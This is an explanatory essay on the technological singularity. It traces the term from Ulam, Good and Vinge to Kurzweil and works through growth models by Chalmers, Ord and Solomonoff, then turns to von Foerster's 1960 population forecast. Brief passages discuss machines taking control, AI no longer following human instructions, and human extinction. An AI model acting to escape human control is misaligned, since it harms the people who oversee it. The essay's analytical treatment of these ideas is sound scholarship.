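# Whether the technological singularity is desirable, and whether it could happen without human involvement

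## What a technological singularity is, and the two questions about it

A technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which self-reinforcing technological progress becomes too fast for humans to follow or steer. In most accounts, artificial intelligence (AI) drives this progress. If people build a machine that is better than they are at designing machines, that machine can design a better one, and so on, and human scientists and engineers may soon have little to add. The idea goes back to the 1950s, and writers have since used the word in incompatible ways. Whether a singularity would be good, and whether it could happen without people, depends on which meaning is used.

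### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The word "singularity" goes back to Ulam (1958), *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, an obituary of his friend John von Neumann, one of the founders of game theory and of the theory of computing. Ulam mentioned a conversation about the acceleration of technology and the changes in human life, in which history seemed to be nearing "some essential singularity", after which human affairs could not go on in their familiar form. That sentence is the only evidence of what was said. It is Ulam's summary, not a quotation, and it does not mention thinking machines. Just before it, Ulam does quote von Neumann directly, on a worry that people might one day stop caring about science. Later writers do not always keep the summary and the quotation separate. For example, a book chapter, Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*, prints the summary as von Neumann's own words.

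In 1951, Alan Turing (as quoted by Transpolitica) thought it probable that machine thinking, once started, would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and that we should expect the machines to take control. He said little about how this would happen. The statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). He imagined a machine that could far surpass the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Good argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, this machine would design better machines than people can, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. He concluded that people would not need to invent anything after the first such machine.

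Good made that last claim on the condition that the machine is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", according to the passage reproduced in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*. People often leave out this condition when they quote him. Even so, his paper opens by stating that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early.

Most writers now prefer the word superintelligence for what Good had in mind, an AI system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI capability caused by AI systems building better AI systems. Recursive self-improvement is a broader term for any repeated use of AI to improve AI, however much of the work people still do.

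Good did not call this a singularity. The science fiction writer and mathematician Vernor Vinge introduced the term in a 1983 magazine article, according to *The Singularity*, a philosopher's analysis of the argument (Chalmers, 2010). Vinge compared the coming transition to the centre of a black hole because our understanding would not reach into it. He made the case at greater length in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), telling a symposium sponsored by NASA that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, by 2023, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He also gave a wider window, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

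Vinge described four ways superhuman intelligence might arise. Single computers might achieve it, or large networks might "wake up" together with their users. People might become superhuman through close links with computers, or biologists might improve the human brain. He cared less about the route than the result. He called the singularity a point where "our old models must be discarded", and he thought it required superhuman intellect. Without that, we would only have more technical riches than we could absorb. He read von Neumann as having had only normal progress in mind.

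The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the term in 2005 with *The Singularity Is Near*. His singularity is a period rather than a point in time. He expected technology to grow so fast, before the middle of this century, that its growth would look vertical to "unenhanced biological humanity", although it would remain mathematically finite. He also expected people to merge with their technology, and those who did would presumably find the pace easier to cope with.

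### A date, a horizon and a loop

The term "technological singularity" can mean a date at which a formula goes to infinity, a point in time beyond which prediction fails, or a repeating process in which machines improve machines.

The date comes from assuming hyperbolic growth, in which the percentage growth rate rises as the quantity gets bigger, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. In exponential growth the percentage rate is constant, so each doubling takes the same time. Savings at 7 per cent interest, for example, double about every ten years but never become infinite. Chalmers quotes an example of hyperbolic growth that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, gave in 1996. In it, AI systems as capable as people need two years of work to double the speed of computers. Once they run on the faster computers, they do the next two years' work in one calendar year, the next in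 six months, and the next in three. Two years plus one year plus six months, and so on, never adds up to more than four years. On paper, then, infinitely many doublings fit into four years, whereas exponential growth from the same start would produce two.

Mathematicians call such a date a singularity. Yudkowsky no longer endorses the argument for one, and Chalmers points out that the laws of physics would stop any real computer from getting there. The formula must therefore stop describing the world at some time before the date, but growth that follows it for only part of the way could still carry speed and intelligence far past the human level in a short time.

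Of the early authors, von Neumann may have meant a singularity in the mathematical sense. His phrase "essential singularity" is a term from the theory of complex functions, which he knew, for a point near which a function comes as close as one likes to any value. But one reported sentence is not enough to settle what he meant. *Singularity as phase transition* (2011) treats the remark as a cryptic call to explore a mathematical singularity, and says that Vinge did not follow it. Good's famous passage does not involve infinity. Kurzweil rejected the mathematical reading outright in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, answering a critic that "discussions of infinity are not relevant" because exponential growth is smooth and continuous.

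Vinge's horizon is a claim about human knowledge. Yudkowsky (2007) gives the strongest form of the reasoning. To know where Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, will move, you must play chess as well as it does. Likewise, nobody could say what a superhuman intelligence would do without being at least as intelligent, so the future after its arrival is "absolutely unpredictable". This seems too strong, because a weak player who can't predict Deep Blue's next move can still predict, with some confidence, who will win. Kurzweil also borrowed the image of a black hole, but he held that seeing past the singularity is difficult but not impossible, and that people can still make meaningful statements about the world after it.

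The idea of the loop comes from Good. It explains what drives the change, but not how fast the change goes or how much of it anyone can foresee. Vinge also expected superhuman minds to create still more intelligent ones on ever shorter time scales, but he used "singularity" to name the point at which prediction fails as a result. The loop does not have to lead to runaway growth. If each improvement to an AI system leads, on average, to less than one further improvement of similar size, progress dies down, as a nuclear chain reaction does below critical mass. Yudkowsky uses that comparison for the strong version of the thesis, in which the average is above one.

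Chalmers takes the loop to be the core sense of "singularity", whether or not it involves infinite speed or intelligence. Recent research tends to follow him in substance. *Three types of intelligence explosion*, from the research organisation Forethought, distinguishes between explosions that better software alone could drive, those that also need better chip technology, and those that need faster chip production too.

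Confusing the meanings of "singularity" leads to inconsistent forecasts. A common method extends Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) past the arrival of superhuman AI to predict what computers will do in 2099. Yudkowsky observes that this method contradicts both the strong horizon, which rules out such predictions, and the strong loop, which holds that progress would outpace the old trend as soon as faster minds took over the work.

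One philosophical objection to the term "singularity" is a trilemma. If the term is meant literally, it refers to an artefact of mathematics that probably never occurs in nature. If it is a metaphor for accelerating change, it claims more than the data support, because the data fit an S-shaped curve equally well, and such a curve rises steeply and then levels off. If it is neither literal nor metaphorical, it is nonsense, and we should drop the word.

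From here on, "singularity" has the meaning given at the start: self-reinforcing technological progress that becomes too fast for humans to follow or steer. This definition doesn't require anything to become infinite, and progress that eventually levelled off could still meet it if it was fast enough before then. The trilemma is right that we may be unable to tell from past data whether such a period is coming. That is a reason to doubt the forecast, but we couldn't doubt it without understanding what it means.

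### Could it happen without human involvement?

An essay by a writer named Hay appeared on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) in June 2014. Two of its headings are "Could the singularity happen without human intervention?" and "Is it reasonable to let the singularity happen?" Hay's meaning of "singularity" shifts during the essay. Hay begins with "hyperbolic and unstoppable growth" in AI, which relegates humans to a secondary role in science and technology, then describes a machine that improves itself, and then says the term originally meant a blind spot in our ability to predict. Elsewhere, Hay calls the growth exponential rather than hyperbolic.

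"Without human intervention" is also unclear. It could mean that people do none of the work, that they do not decide what is done, or that they never started the process.

"Without human involvement" could mean without human labour or without human guidance. A washing machine cleans shirts with almost no human labour, but a person decides that the shirts need washing and can stop the machine halfway. Similarly, AI systems might do all the research that goes into their successors while people set the goals and approve each step. Hay is referring to labour when arguing that an AI cannot rebuild its own hardware unless people help it or very capable robots already exist. Prescott (2013), in *The AI singularity and runaway human intelligence*, disputes the usual argument for an AI singularity, which he describes as a point beyond which AI keeps improving "in a runaway fashion without human help".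 "Help" here could mean labour or guidance.

A traffic jam is a better example of a lack of human direction. Hundreds of drivers have each chosen a route, but nobody has decided that there should be a jam. A singularity could lack direction in the same way, even with thousands of human engineers working on it. It could also lack direction because the machines no longer took instructions, which is the case Good's condition about docility was meant to exclude. Chalmers's argument for superintelligence leaves room for human direction because it holds only in the absence of what he calls defeaters, which include disasters, disinclination and active prevention. People might decide that superintelligence is a bad prospect and stop the research.

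Any singularity that starts from our computers would have a human origin, even if people had no part in its later stages. It would be like an abandoned orchard, which somebody planted even if no one has pruned it for fifty years. Good expected ultraintelligent machines to design all the later machines, but he assumed that "Man" would construct the first. Vinge wrote, "We are the initiators", and compared the event to an avalanche set off by something small. He also thought that the trigger might surprise even the researchers responsible for it, in which case the singularity would have a human origin without anyone having chosen it.

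So the answer to Hay's question can be yes for one kind of involvement and no for another. Even if AI could do all the work, people would not necessarily lose control of it, and the fact that humans built the first computer does not mean they would keep control.

### Desirable for whom?

Hay's other question is whether it is reasonable to *let* a singularity happen, which is not quite the same as whether the outcome would be good. It may be unreasonable to stake a house on a lottery even if the prize is desirable. Hay answers that the gamble is not sane, and that humans do not need a singularity to live much better lives. To assess this answer, we need to know how good the gains and how bad the losses could be, and who would win and who would lose. Chalmers names a cure for all known diseases and an end to poverty as possible gains, and an end to the human race as a possible loss.

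"Desirable" could mean desirable for people now alive. A woman of eighty with an incurable illness has a great deal to gain from very fast medical progress and few years of life to lose, while her grandson has more at stake. Philosophers call a view person-affecting if it judges an outcome by its effects on people who exist now or who will exist whatever we choose. That includes some people not yet born, but not those whose existence depends on the choice.

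"Desirable" could also mean good for humanity as a species, which raises the questions of whether there will still be human beings in a thousand years and whether they will run their own affairs. Survival alone may not be enough. Vinge thought extinction was possible but perhaps not the most frightening prospect, and asked his readers to consider the different ways we treat animals. The novelist David Brin, whom Transpolitica quotes, described a "positive singularity" as one in which ordinary people could share in the advances and improve themselves, but nobody would be forced to. Kurzweil's merger of humans and machines is hard to judge by this standard, because if our descendants are mostly machine, it is not obvious whether the species has survived.

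The impersonal view counts the good of all possible future beings, including those who will exist only if we act in certain ways. If machines can have lives that go well or badly, it counts them too. Suppose everyone now alive lives to a great age in excellent health, no more children are born, and machines with long and happy lives gradually take over the planet. People now alive would do very well and the human species would come to an end, and on the impersonal view this might be the best thing that ever happened.

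## How self-reinforcing progress could become hyperbolic

Good's argument leaves open how far the machines would go and how fast. Each improvement might be smaller than the one before, or take longer. Whether the improvements lead to runaway growth depends on how large each one is and how long it takes. Chalmers dealt mostly with size. The growth equations that economists use combine size and time into one number. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, separates them and finds that time matters more than most people had assumed.

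### From AI to AI++

Chalmers uses "AI" to mean a system at least as intelligent as an average person. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++, his label for superintelligence, is as far beyond that human as that human is beyond a mouse. He argues that people will build AI within centuries, that AI+ will follow within decades, and AI++ within decades of AI+, unless something like a war or a ban prevents it.

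Chalmers argued that AI is possible mainly on the grounds that if the brain is a machine, and we can eventually simulate any machine closely enough, then we can build something that behaves as intelligently as a brain does. He also argued that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster. Replying to his critics in 2012, he treated this second argument as secondary, partly because of a selection effect. Even if intelligence evolves on only one planet in a billion, everyone who wonders about the odds lives on such a planet, so our existence doesn't show that intelligence evolves easily.

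To get from AI to AI+, people need a method they can keep improving. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but nobody expects to improve that method enough to produce geniuses. Copying a brain into a computer has a similar drawback, because making the copy more accurate wouldn't make it more intelligent. Machine learning looks better, because researchers can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer.

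The argument depends mostly on the step from AI+ to AI++, which relies on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each machine can design a successor 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, 49 generations are enough for a hundredfold increase. But if the gains halve each time, from 10 per cent to 5 per cent, then 2.5 per cent, and so on, the machines keep improving for ever without getting more than about 21 per cent above where they started.

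Chalmers thinks the shrinking case is less likely. He points out that the difference between Alan Turing and an average person is fairly small, but Turing designed a computer and the average person has designed nothing of importance. The example is suggestive, but it is a single comparison within one species, and the next generation of machines might face a much harder design problem than Turing did. Chalmers also notes that the thesis only has to hold for one type of system, over enough generations to reach AI++.

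The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that a series of ever smaller increases reaches a limit. Chalmers answered that his definitions already require each machine to beat its predecessor by at least a fixed amount. This answers the formal objection, but the argument then depends on whether each machine can build a successor that much better. Chalmers more or less accepts this. He suspects that his argument may depend entirely on the proportionality thesis, and he was disappointed that none of his commentators focused on it.

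A teacher who heard him speak at Berkeley gave him a parody of the argument. A superteacher is better at teaching than any existing teacher. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher would train even better teachers, and there would be a "teaching explosion". We don't expect one, presumably because pupils don't improve in proportion to their teacher's excellence, and because human brains can only take in so much. A defender of Good has to explain why designing AI is different. One possible answer is that a designer can change the machine's "brain", while a teacher has to work with the brain the pupil already has.

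Prinz (2012), in *Singularity and Inevitable Doom*, objected that Chalmers's reasoning would also show that the singularity already exists. According to Chalmers, the objection draws on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's simulation argument. If civilisations usually reach superintelligence, they will probably run many simulations of minds like ours. Simulated minds would then outnumber unsimulated ones, so we would probably be simulated ourselves. Our makers would be superintelligent, and Prinz expects them to destroy us before we can build an AI++ that threatens them.

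Chalmers answered that superintelligent scientists would leave most of their simulations running unwatched, as we leave a computer running overnight, and that an unwatched simulation is little danger to anyone outside it. A simpler answer is that being switched off by our makers would be a catastrophe, and Chalmers's conclusion always allowed for catastrophes. The simulation argument gives us a strange reason to expect one, but it doesn't weaken the proportionality thesis.

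Even if every premise is true, the argument doesn't show that progress would be fast enough to be an explosion in the ordinary sense, because it doesn't specify how long each generation takes. If each machine took fifty years to design a successor 10 per cent better, the hundredfold increase would take more than two thousand years. To get "soon after", Chalmers adds the assumption that AI+ will run on much faster hardware than a brain.

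### The growth equation

Let A be some measure of how capable AI is. The usual way to put the loop into mathematics is the equation

dA/dt = kA^p

The left side is the speed at which A rises. On the right, k is a constant that sets the general pace, and the growth exponent p (Ord calls it r) determines how strongly the speed depends on A's current level. Whenever A doubles, the speed is multiplied by 2^p.

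If p is 1, the speed doubles when A doubles, and growth is exponential. If p is above 1, growth is hyperbolic. If p is below 1, the percentage growth rate falls as A rises, so each doubling takes longer than the last.

Suppose A starts at 1 and k is 0.1 a year, so A initially grows at 10 per cent a year in all three cases.

| Year | p = ½ | p = 1 (exponential) | p = 2 (hyperbolic) |
|---|---|---|---|
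| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 7.5 | 1.89 | 2.12 | 4 |
| 8.75 | 2.07 | 2.40 | 8 |
| 10 | 2.25 | 2.72 | infinite |

With p = 2, the solution is A = 10/(10 − t). The first doubling takes five years, the second two and a half, and the third one and a quarter. The growth rate is 20 per cent a year when A reaches 2, 40 per cent when it reaches 4, and 80 per cent when it reaches 8. With exponential growth from the same start, A would still be less than triple its initial value at year 10.

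Hyperbolic growth can be slow. When A starts at 1, it becomes infinite after 1/(k(p − 1)) years. With k still at 0.1, that is ten years if p is 2, a hundred years if p is 1.1, and a thousand if p is 1.01. At year 10, the curve with p = 1.1 has reached 2.87 and the exponential 2.72. With noisy measurements, the two curves would be hard to tell apart.

Chalmers's thesis yields only exponential growth (p = 1) if each machine is better than the last by the same percentage and takes the same time to design. Growth can be hyperbolic only if the percentages rise or the design times fall.

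Ord sets out a derivation, which several recent papers use, showing how p could be above 1. It starts from a standard model of research, due to the economist Charles Jones, in which two things slow progress. First, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles their output, because some of them duplicate each other's work, so labour enters with a power λ of at most 1. Second, ideas get harder to find as technology advances, which subtracts β from the exponent of A. With a fixed number of human researchers, p is 1 − β, and growth is slower than exponential. But if AI does the research and A measures how efficiently it uses its chips, doubling A also doubles the number of digital researchers that fit on those chips, and p rises to 1 + λ − β. If λ is 0.7, for example, p is 1.3 when β is 0.4 and 0.8 when β is 0.9. Growth is therefore hyperbolic if λ is greater than β, meaning that the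 gain from having more researchers outweighs the growing difficulty of the work. Economists have tried to estimate that balance.

Ord points out that this model leaves out gains in intelligence. The supply of labour explodes as the number of digital researchers grows, but each researcher is only as able as a human. He treats the model as something like a lower bound, because AI systems could also use some of their research to make themselves more intelligent.

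Many economists have avoided values of the exponent p above 1 on principle. In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Sandberg describes a pair who argued that a plausible model must neither reach infinite knowledge at a finite date nor have knowledge start from nothing at a finite date in the past. Only p = 1 meets both conditions. Sandberg objects that a growth model need not hold for all time. Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity also give infinite values in places, and physicists take these as signs that the theory stops applying there.

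A model may describe a lot of growth even if it fails before the date when it predicts infinity. Suppose A can never exceed 1,000 times its starting level. In the p = 2 example, the curve without this limit reaches that level less than four days before year 10. A real ceiling would bend the curve somewhat earlier, but the hyperbola could still be a good approximation for over nine years.

### Faster than exponential, with no infinite date

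In the equation with A^p, any growth faster than exponential leads to a mathematical singularity. Ord shows that this is a peculiarity of the formula. He replaces kA^p with an unspecified function f(A), the speed of growth at each level, and asks how long A takes to climb to infinity. At level A, a small further rise takes a time proportional to 1/f(A). Adding up these times all the way from the starting level gives

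t\* = ∫ dA / f(A), from the starting level to infinity

If the total is finite, A becomes infinite at the date t\*. Ord calls this the blow-up condition. He also requires f(A) to stay above zero, since otherwise A would stall at a finite value. For f(A) = 0.1A², starting at A = 1, the total is ten years, as in the table.

Growth is faster than exponential whenever f(A)/A, the percentage growth rate, rises without limit. This condition is weaker than the blow-up condition. If f(A) is A log A, for example, the percentage rate keeps rising, but the integral is infinite, so A stays finite at every date. The logarithm of A grows exponentially, and so, roughly, does the number of digits in A. If the logarithm doubles every year and A starts at 10, A reaches 100, 10,000 and 100,000,000 over the next three years, and has 1,025 digits after ten. For growth to be hyperbolic, the doubling times of A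 must also shrink fast enough that their sum is finite.

Ord gives a case in which A log A would be natural. Suppose there are A AI researchers, and each contributes in proportion to log A because they all learn a little from one another. Kurzweil had reasoned the same way about networks in an exchange with Vinge and the computer scientist Hans Moravec. When the number of people on the internet doubles, it serves twice as many people, but its value to each of them rises only a little. Kurzweil preferred this form partly because he could not see how a finite world would produce infinite knowledge.

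An earlier model of Kurzweil's also produced fast growth without reaching infinity at a finite date, but for a different reason. In that model, knowledge and technology drive each other, while computing resources grow exponentially on their own. Sandberg asks why they should grow independently, since a more knowledgeable and richer economy would presumably spend more on computers. He notes that with any feedback of that kind, the model again reaches infinity at a finite date. Kurzweil's forecast therefore differed from Moravec's partly because it assumed that spending on computers doesn't depend on progress in knowledge and technology.

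Only a small change in the equation separates exponential growth from growth that reaches infinity at a finite date. If A grows at a rate of A(log A)², there is a mathematical singularity. If the rate has a slightly lower power of A, such as A^0.99 log A, growth is eventually slower than exponential, but the percentage growth rate keeps rising until A is about 10^43, far beyond any level at which we could hope to test the formula. Ord admits that his classification depends on what happens as A goes to infinity, and he hopes that it will also be natural in a finite world. In this example, though, it would mislead anyone who used it as a forecast.

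### The length of the loop

Differential equations treat improvement as continuous, but AI systems improve in rounds. A team, human or artificial, designs a change, trains a system with it, and only then has a better system to work with. Ord compares this to the howl of feedback between a microphone and its loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in steps of that length. A smooth curve describes such short steps well, but a round of AI development may take months or years.

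Suppose that each round takes exactly one year and adds A² to A. Starting from 1, A goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then, after five years, to over three million. In the continuous version of the same rule, dA/dt = A², A becomes infinite after one year. In the version with rounds, A is only 2 by then, and it stays finite at every later date because only a finite number of rounds have taken place, each adding a finite amount. The same is true for any rule with finite gains, even if the rounds get shorter, as long as they never fall below some minimum length, such as a week or a second.

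The generation time is the time one full round takes, and it is different from the doubling time. In the example, A doubles once in the first year and more than five times in the fourth, so its average doubling time falls from a year to under ten weeks and keeps falling towards zero. The generation time stays at one year, so there is no singularity, though someone watching only the doubling time might well predict one.

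Ord's main theorem is that, when progress comes in rounds, A has a mathematical singularity if and only if the generation times have a finite sum and the gains have an infinite sum. If the generation times shrink too slowly, their sum is infinite and only finitely many rounds can take place before any given date, so even very large gains cannot produce a singularity. If the gains have a finite sum, A stays below some fixed level even after infinitely many rounds. When both conditions hold, infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time and carry A past every level.

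He gives two examples, expressed here in years. In the first, the nth round takes 1/n of a year and multiplies A by 2^A. Starting from 1, A reaches 2 after one year, 8 after eighteen months and 2,048 after twenty-two months. Three months later it has 620 digits. There is still no mathematical singularity, because the total time, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on, is infinite. In the second, the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 of a year, which is slightly less, and adds only 1/n to A. This example does have a mathematical singularity, a little after year 100, even though A takes about 64 years to gain its first hundred points.

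Growth does not need a mathematical singularity to be dangerous or hard to follow. Growth that never reaches infinity at a finite date could still overwhelm people within about two years, while growth that is headed for such a date could seem unremarkable for decades.

### Solomonoff's model, with a floor

The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff proposed a mechanism in 1985 that does shorten the generation time. In Yudkowsky's short version of it, AI systems speed up the computers they run on, and each doubling takes half as long as the last. The generation times of 2, 1, 0.5 years and so on add up to 4 years. This sum is finite, as Ord's theorem requires, so progress would become infinite at year 4.

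Sandberg describes Solomonoff's formal version, in which spending on AI buys computing power, which adds to the community of researchers, human and artificial. A larger community shortens the doubling time of computing power per dollar. If that doubling time starts at four years, the model reaches infinity a little under five years after AI reaches roughly human ability. Cutting the rate of spending to a tenth extends this to about 11 years, and cutting it to a hundredth extends it to about 21, less than five times the original wait.

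Moravec later found that the design times can have a finite sum even if computers do not speed up exponentially. It is enough for the nth generation of machines to be n² times as fast as the first, but n times as fast is not quite enough. The dividing line is close to n log n log log n, with further logarithms after that. In his model of human and machine researchers working together, knowledge grows steadily for a long time while humans do most of the work, then goes to infinity soon after the machines overtake them.

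Solomonoff's mechanism assumes that each doubling is no harder than the last, but chip research has become much harder. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of a paper against the singularity hypothesis cites an estimate that the productivity of this research fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. Spread over about twenty doublings, that is roughly 14 per cent more work each time. Adding this to Solomonoff's series moves the date at which progress becomes infinite from year 4 to about year 4.7. The doublings stop getting shorter only if each takes at least twice as much work as the one before. This calculation leaves out money, factories and duplicated effort among researchers, so it makes the model look stronger than it is, but it suggests that harder research alone might not be enough to stop the process.

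A minimum generation time would be enough to keep growth finite. Suppose that no doubling can take less than three months, because making and installing new chips takes at least that long. The first four doublings take 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.25 years, as before. After 3.75 years, computers are 16 times as fast as at the start, and from then on they double in speed every three months, which is exponential growth of 16-fold a year. At year 4, when the original series reaches infinity, they are 32 times as fast as at the start. At year 6 they are about 8,000 times as fast, compared with 8 times if they had kept doubling every two years.

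Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to be brought arbitrarily close to zero. The loops by which AI might improve AI differ enormously in length. Developing a successor to the current method of printing chips takes decades, improving the main training of a model takes months, and rewriting the software that surrounds a model and gives it tools and instructions can take seconds. Software around an unchanged model can only improve so much, so the fastest loop would soon stop producing gains unless the slower ones kept supplying better models.

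### Phases and ceilings

If there is a minimum generation time and each round brings the same percentage gain, Ord expects an intelligence explosion to go through four phases. At first, people do the research and A grows exponentially at a human pace. As AI does more of the research, the rounds get shorter and the growth rate rises, so A grows faster than exponentially. Once the rounds are as short as they can be, growth is exponential again, but at a higher rate than when people did the research. Finally, A approaches a ceiling and levels off. If each round added a fixed amount instead, growth would become linear once the rounds reached their minimum length. If the percentage gain kept rising, growth could stay faster than exponential until the ceiling.

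Several things could set the ceiling. Intelligence may have limits, since even a perfect reasoner needs experiments to learn some things and cannot predict every chaotic system. Resources may run out. Our solar system has one of the galaxy's roughly 200 billion stars, and the volume of space anyone can reach grows only with the cube of time, far slower than exponential growth. The best possible silicon chip may fall well short of the physical limits of computing, and the best possible neural network well short of the best possible algorithm. Training data may be missing for skills that people never write down. Progress might stall even earlier because of some limitation in the AI that began it.

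Nothing in the mathematics supports some writers' assumption that an explosion ends in something close to omniscience. If explosions can end at different ceilings, those that begin with different AI systems might reach different levels, and the winner of a race might remain below a rival that started later with a better design.

### The choice of measure

So far A has been "some measure of how capable AI is". Which measure we choose can make a mathematical singularity appear or disappear.

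If an AI system starts out failing at every task of some kind, and its failure rate falls by ten percentage points a year, it will fail half the time after five years, a quarter of the time after seven and a half years, and never after ten years. The number of tasks it attempts per failure will be 1 at the start, 2 at year 5, 4 at year 7.5, and infinite at year 10. These are the numbers in the p = 2 column of the table. The system's progress is steady when measured by failure rate but hyperbolic when measured by tasks per failure. The infinite value at year 10 means only that the system has stopped making mistakes on these tasks.

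Ord gives a similar example using the mean time between failures. He calls the result a coordinate singularity, a term from physics for an infinity that comes from the way we measure. Karl Schwarzschild's description of a black hole, published in 1916, gave infinities at the hole's edge and centre, and physicists took decades to establish that a change of coordinates removes only the one at the edge. Ord suspects that a popular measure of AI progress behaves like time between failures. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks they can complete, in hours of human work. An infinite value would mean perfect reliability on tasks of that kind, but the system might still be poor at learning from experience or at inventing things.

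Taking logarithms is a less drastic change of scale. Chess ratings are a logarithmic measure of playing strength, so chess programs whose ratings rise in a straight line are improving exponentially in their odds of beating a given opponent. Growth that is faster than exponential on one scale can therefore be slower on another. Chalmers recognized that his own argument could fail if intelligence were measured on a different scale, perhaps a logarithmic one. Whether growth becomes infinite at a finite date depends much less on the scale, because if a number rises without limit as that date approaches, so does its logarithm.

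It also matters whether explosive growth in one capacity would improve others. Chalmers tried to restate his argument without the notion of intelligence, using only a capacity that amplifies itself, such as programming ability, and other capacities we care about that rise with it. He finds this link more plausible for scientific ability than for happiness. Much recent progress has come from training AI systems on problems whose answers a computer can check, and Ord similarly doubts that unlimited computing power alone would make them good at work that can't be checked automatically. AI could therefore go through a complete singularity in efficiency and still be worse than people at some things.

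### What "hyperbolic" and "unstoppable" can mean

Hay's essay described the singularity as hyperbolic and unstoppable growth. AI progress can reasonably be called hyperbolic if a hyperbola fits some sensible measure of it better than an exponential does over some stretch of time. This doesn't mean that anything important becomes infinite, and rising growth rates are not enough to show that progress is hyperbolic. Ord imagines an AI measure that grows by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after. If the pattern continued, growth would be faster than exponential but would not reach infinity at any finite date. Ord argues that no stretch of data can settle whether growth will reach infinity at a finite date unless we already know the form of the equation, because slow growth now could become extreme later, and extreme growth now could later slow.

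A technological singularity doesn't require hyperbolic growth. If AI made research ten times as fast and changed nothing else, we would get a decade's progress every year. The growth curve would keep its shape, but people might still be unable to follow or steer what was happening.

The growth equation does not show that progress would be unstoppable. With p above 1, A keeps rising until the infinite date because the equation contains nothing that could stop it. Solomonoff's model does include the rate of spending on AI, and if we set that to zero, the research community stops growing at once, however close the infinite date was. Ord lists several restrictions that governments or companies might impose, including enforced pauses and a limit on how much AI capability may increase per month. Nobody could derive from his equations whether these restrictions are enforceable.

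Under these equations, even a short delay in deciding whether to stop the process can allow a lot of growth. If a committee met once a year to decide whether to let the p = 2 process continue, A would be 5 times its starting level at the year 8 meeting and 10 times at the year 9 meeting. A would become infinite at year 10, when the committee was next due to meet. If doubling times in Solomonoff's model can't fall below three months, growth never becomes infinite, but computers still become 16 times as fast between one meeting and the next.

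## Whether history and AI measurements show such growth

The best-known search for hyperbolic growth in real data was a study of world population. In November 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two of his students, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026* in *Science*. They fitted a hyperbola to 24 population estimates covering about two thousand years. The curve matched the estimates with a typical error of about 7 per cent and went to infinity in late 2026.

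### The population curve

Their formula was

population = 179 billion / (2026.87 − year)^0.99

Because the power is almost 1, the population is roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left. In 1958, with 69 years left, that gives about 2.7 billion people, slightly below the true figure. The growth exponent p is about 2, so each doubling takes about half the remaining time.

Von Foerster and his students expected this shape because people can talk to each other and cooperate, so a larger population might find more ways to feed and protect itself, and grow faster. In most species, crowding slows growth because more animals compete for the same food. They calculated that Charlemagne, with the population figures of his day, could have predicted the date to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30. They put their own error at five and a half years either way. That margin covers the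 scatter of the points around the curve, but not the chance that the population would stop following the curve.

World population no longer follows the formula, which gives about 480 billion people for 1 July 2026. The actual population in 2026 is 8.3 billion, four times as many as a century earlier, according to *Planet Earth's Increasing Population of 8 Billion* (Chamie, 2026).

Our World in Data's *Global population growth peaked six decades ago* shows that the growth rate peaked at over 2 per cent a year in 1963, only three years after the article appeared. But the population didn't fall behind the forecast until about 1993, according to The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* (2026). As late as 1987, Stuart Umpleby published a paper called *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*.

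The delay follows from the formula, which in 1963 required growth of only about 1.6 per cent a year. The population was growing faster than that, so it got ahead of the forecast and took decades to fall behind. By 1996 the formula required 3.2 per cent, about as fast as Somalia's population grows now. So for roughly thirty years the totals kept matching the forecast even though its mechanism had already failed. The growth rate shows much sooner than the totals whether growth is still hyperbolic.

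Demographers had objected from the start that a human population can't double in less than the nine months of a pregnancy. This is another form of Ord's minimum generation time, and the formula's doubling time falls below it about eighteen months before the final date. Actual growth never reached this limit, because people started having fewer children. International Business Times UK's *End of the World Prediction* attributes this to easier access to contraception, better education and more jobs for women, the growth of cities, and changes in what families wanted.

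Von Foerster and his students proposed a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would hold the population steady by cutting the birth rate to about half its 1960 level, or slightly more than two children per family. The birth rate has since fallen by slightly more than half. The Egyptian news site Sada El-Balad's *الإحصاء يعلن وصول سكان مصر لـ 108.6 مليون نسمة* (2026) gives a world average of 2.23 children per woman. Apart from some national policies, the fall came from hundreds of millions of couples deciding separately, not from a peoplo-stat. The United Nations now expects the population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s (Foxen, *Growing or shrinking?*, 2024).

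Physics of Risk's *End of the world in 2026?* lets readers adjust the hyperbola's formula, and suggests that a date around 2100 with a power of 1.17 also fits reasonably well. That should make us trust such dates less, since curves that reach infinity about seventy years apart can pass near the same points.

### Ideas, people and output

Population matters here mainly because it may have driven technology. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer examined growth over the last million years and found, as Ord summarizes it, that the growth rate was roughly proportional to the population at the time. His explanation was that a world with twice as many people has twice as many potential inventors, and everybody benefits from what they invent because one person can use an idea without stopping anyone else from using it. In a poor farming society, better technology mostly fed more people instead of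 making each person richer, and the larger population then had more ideas.

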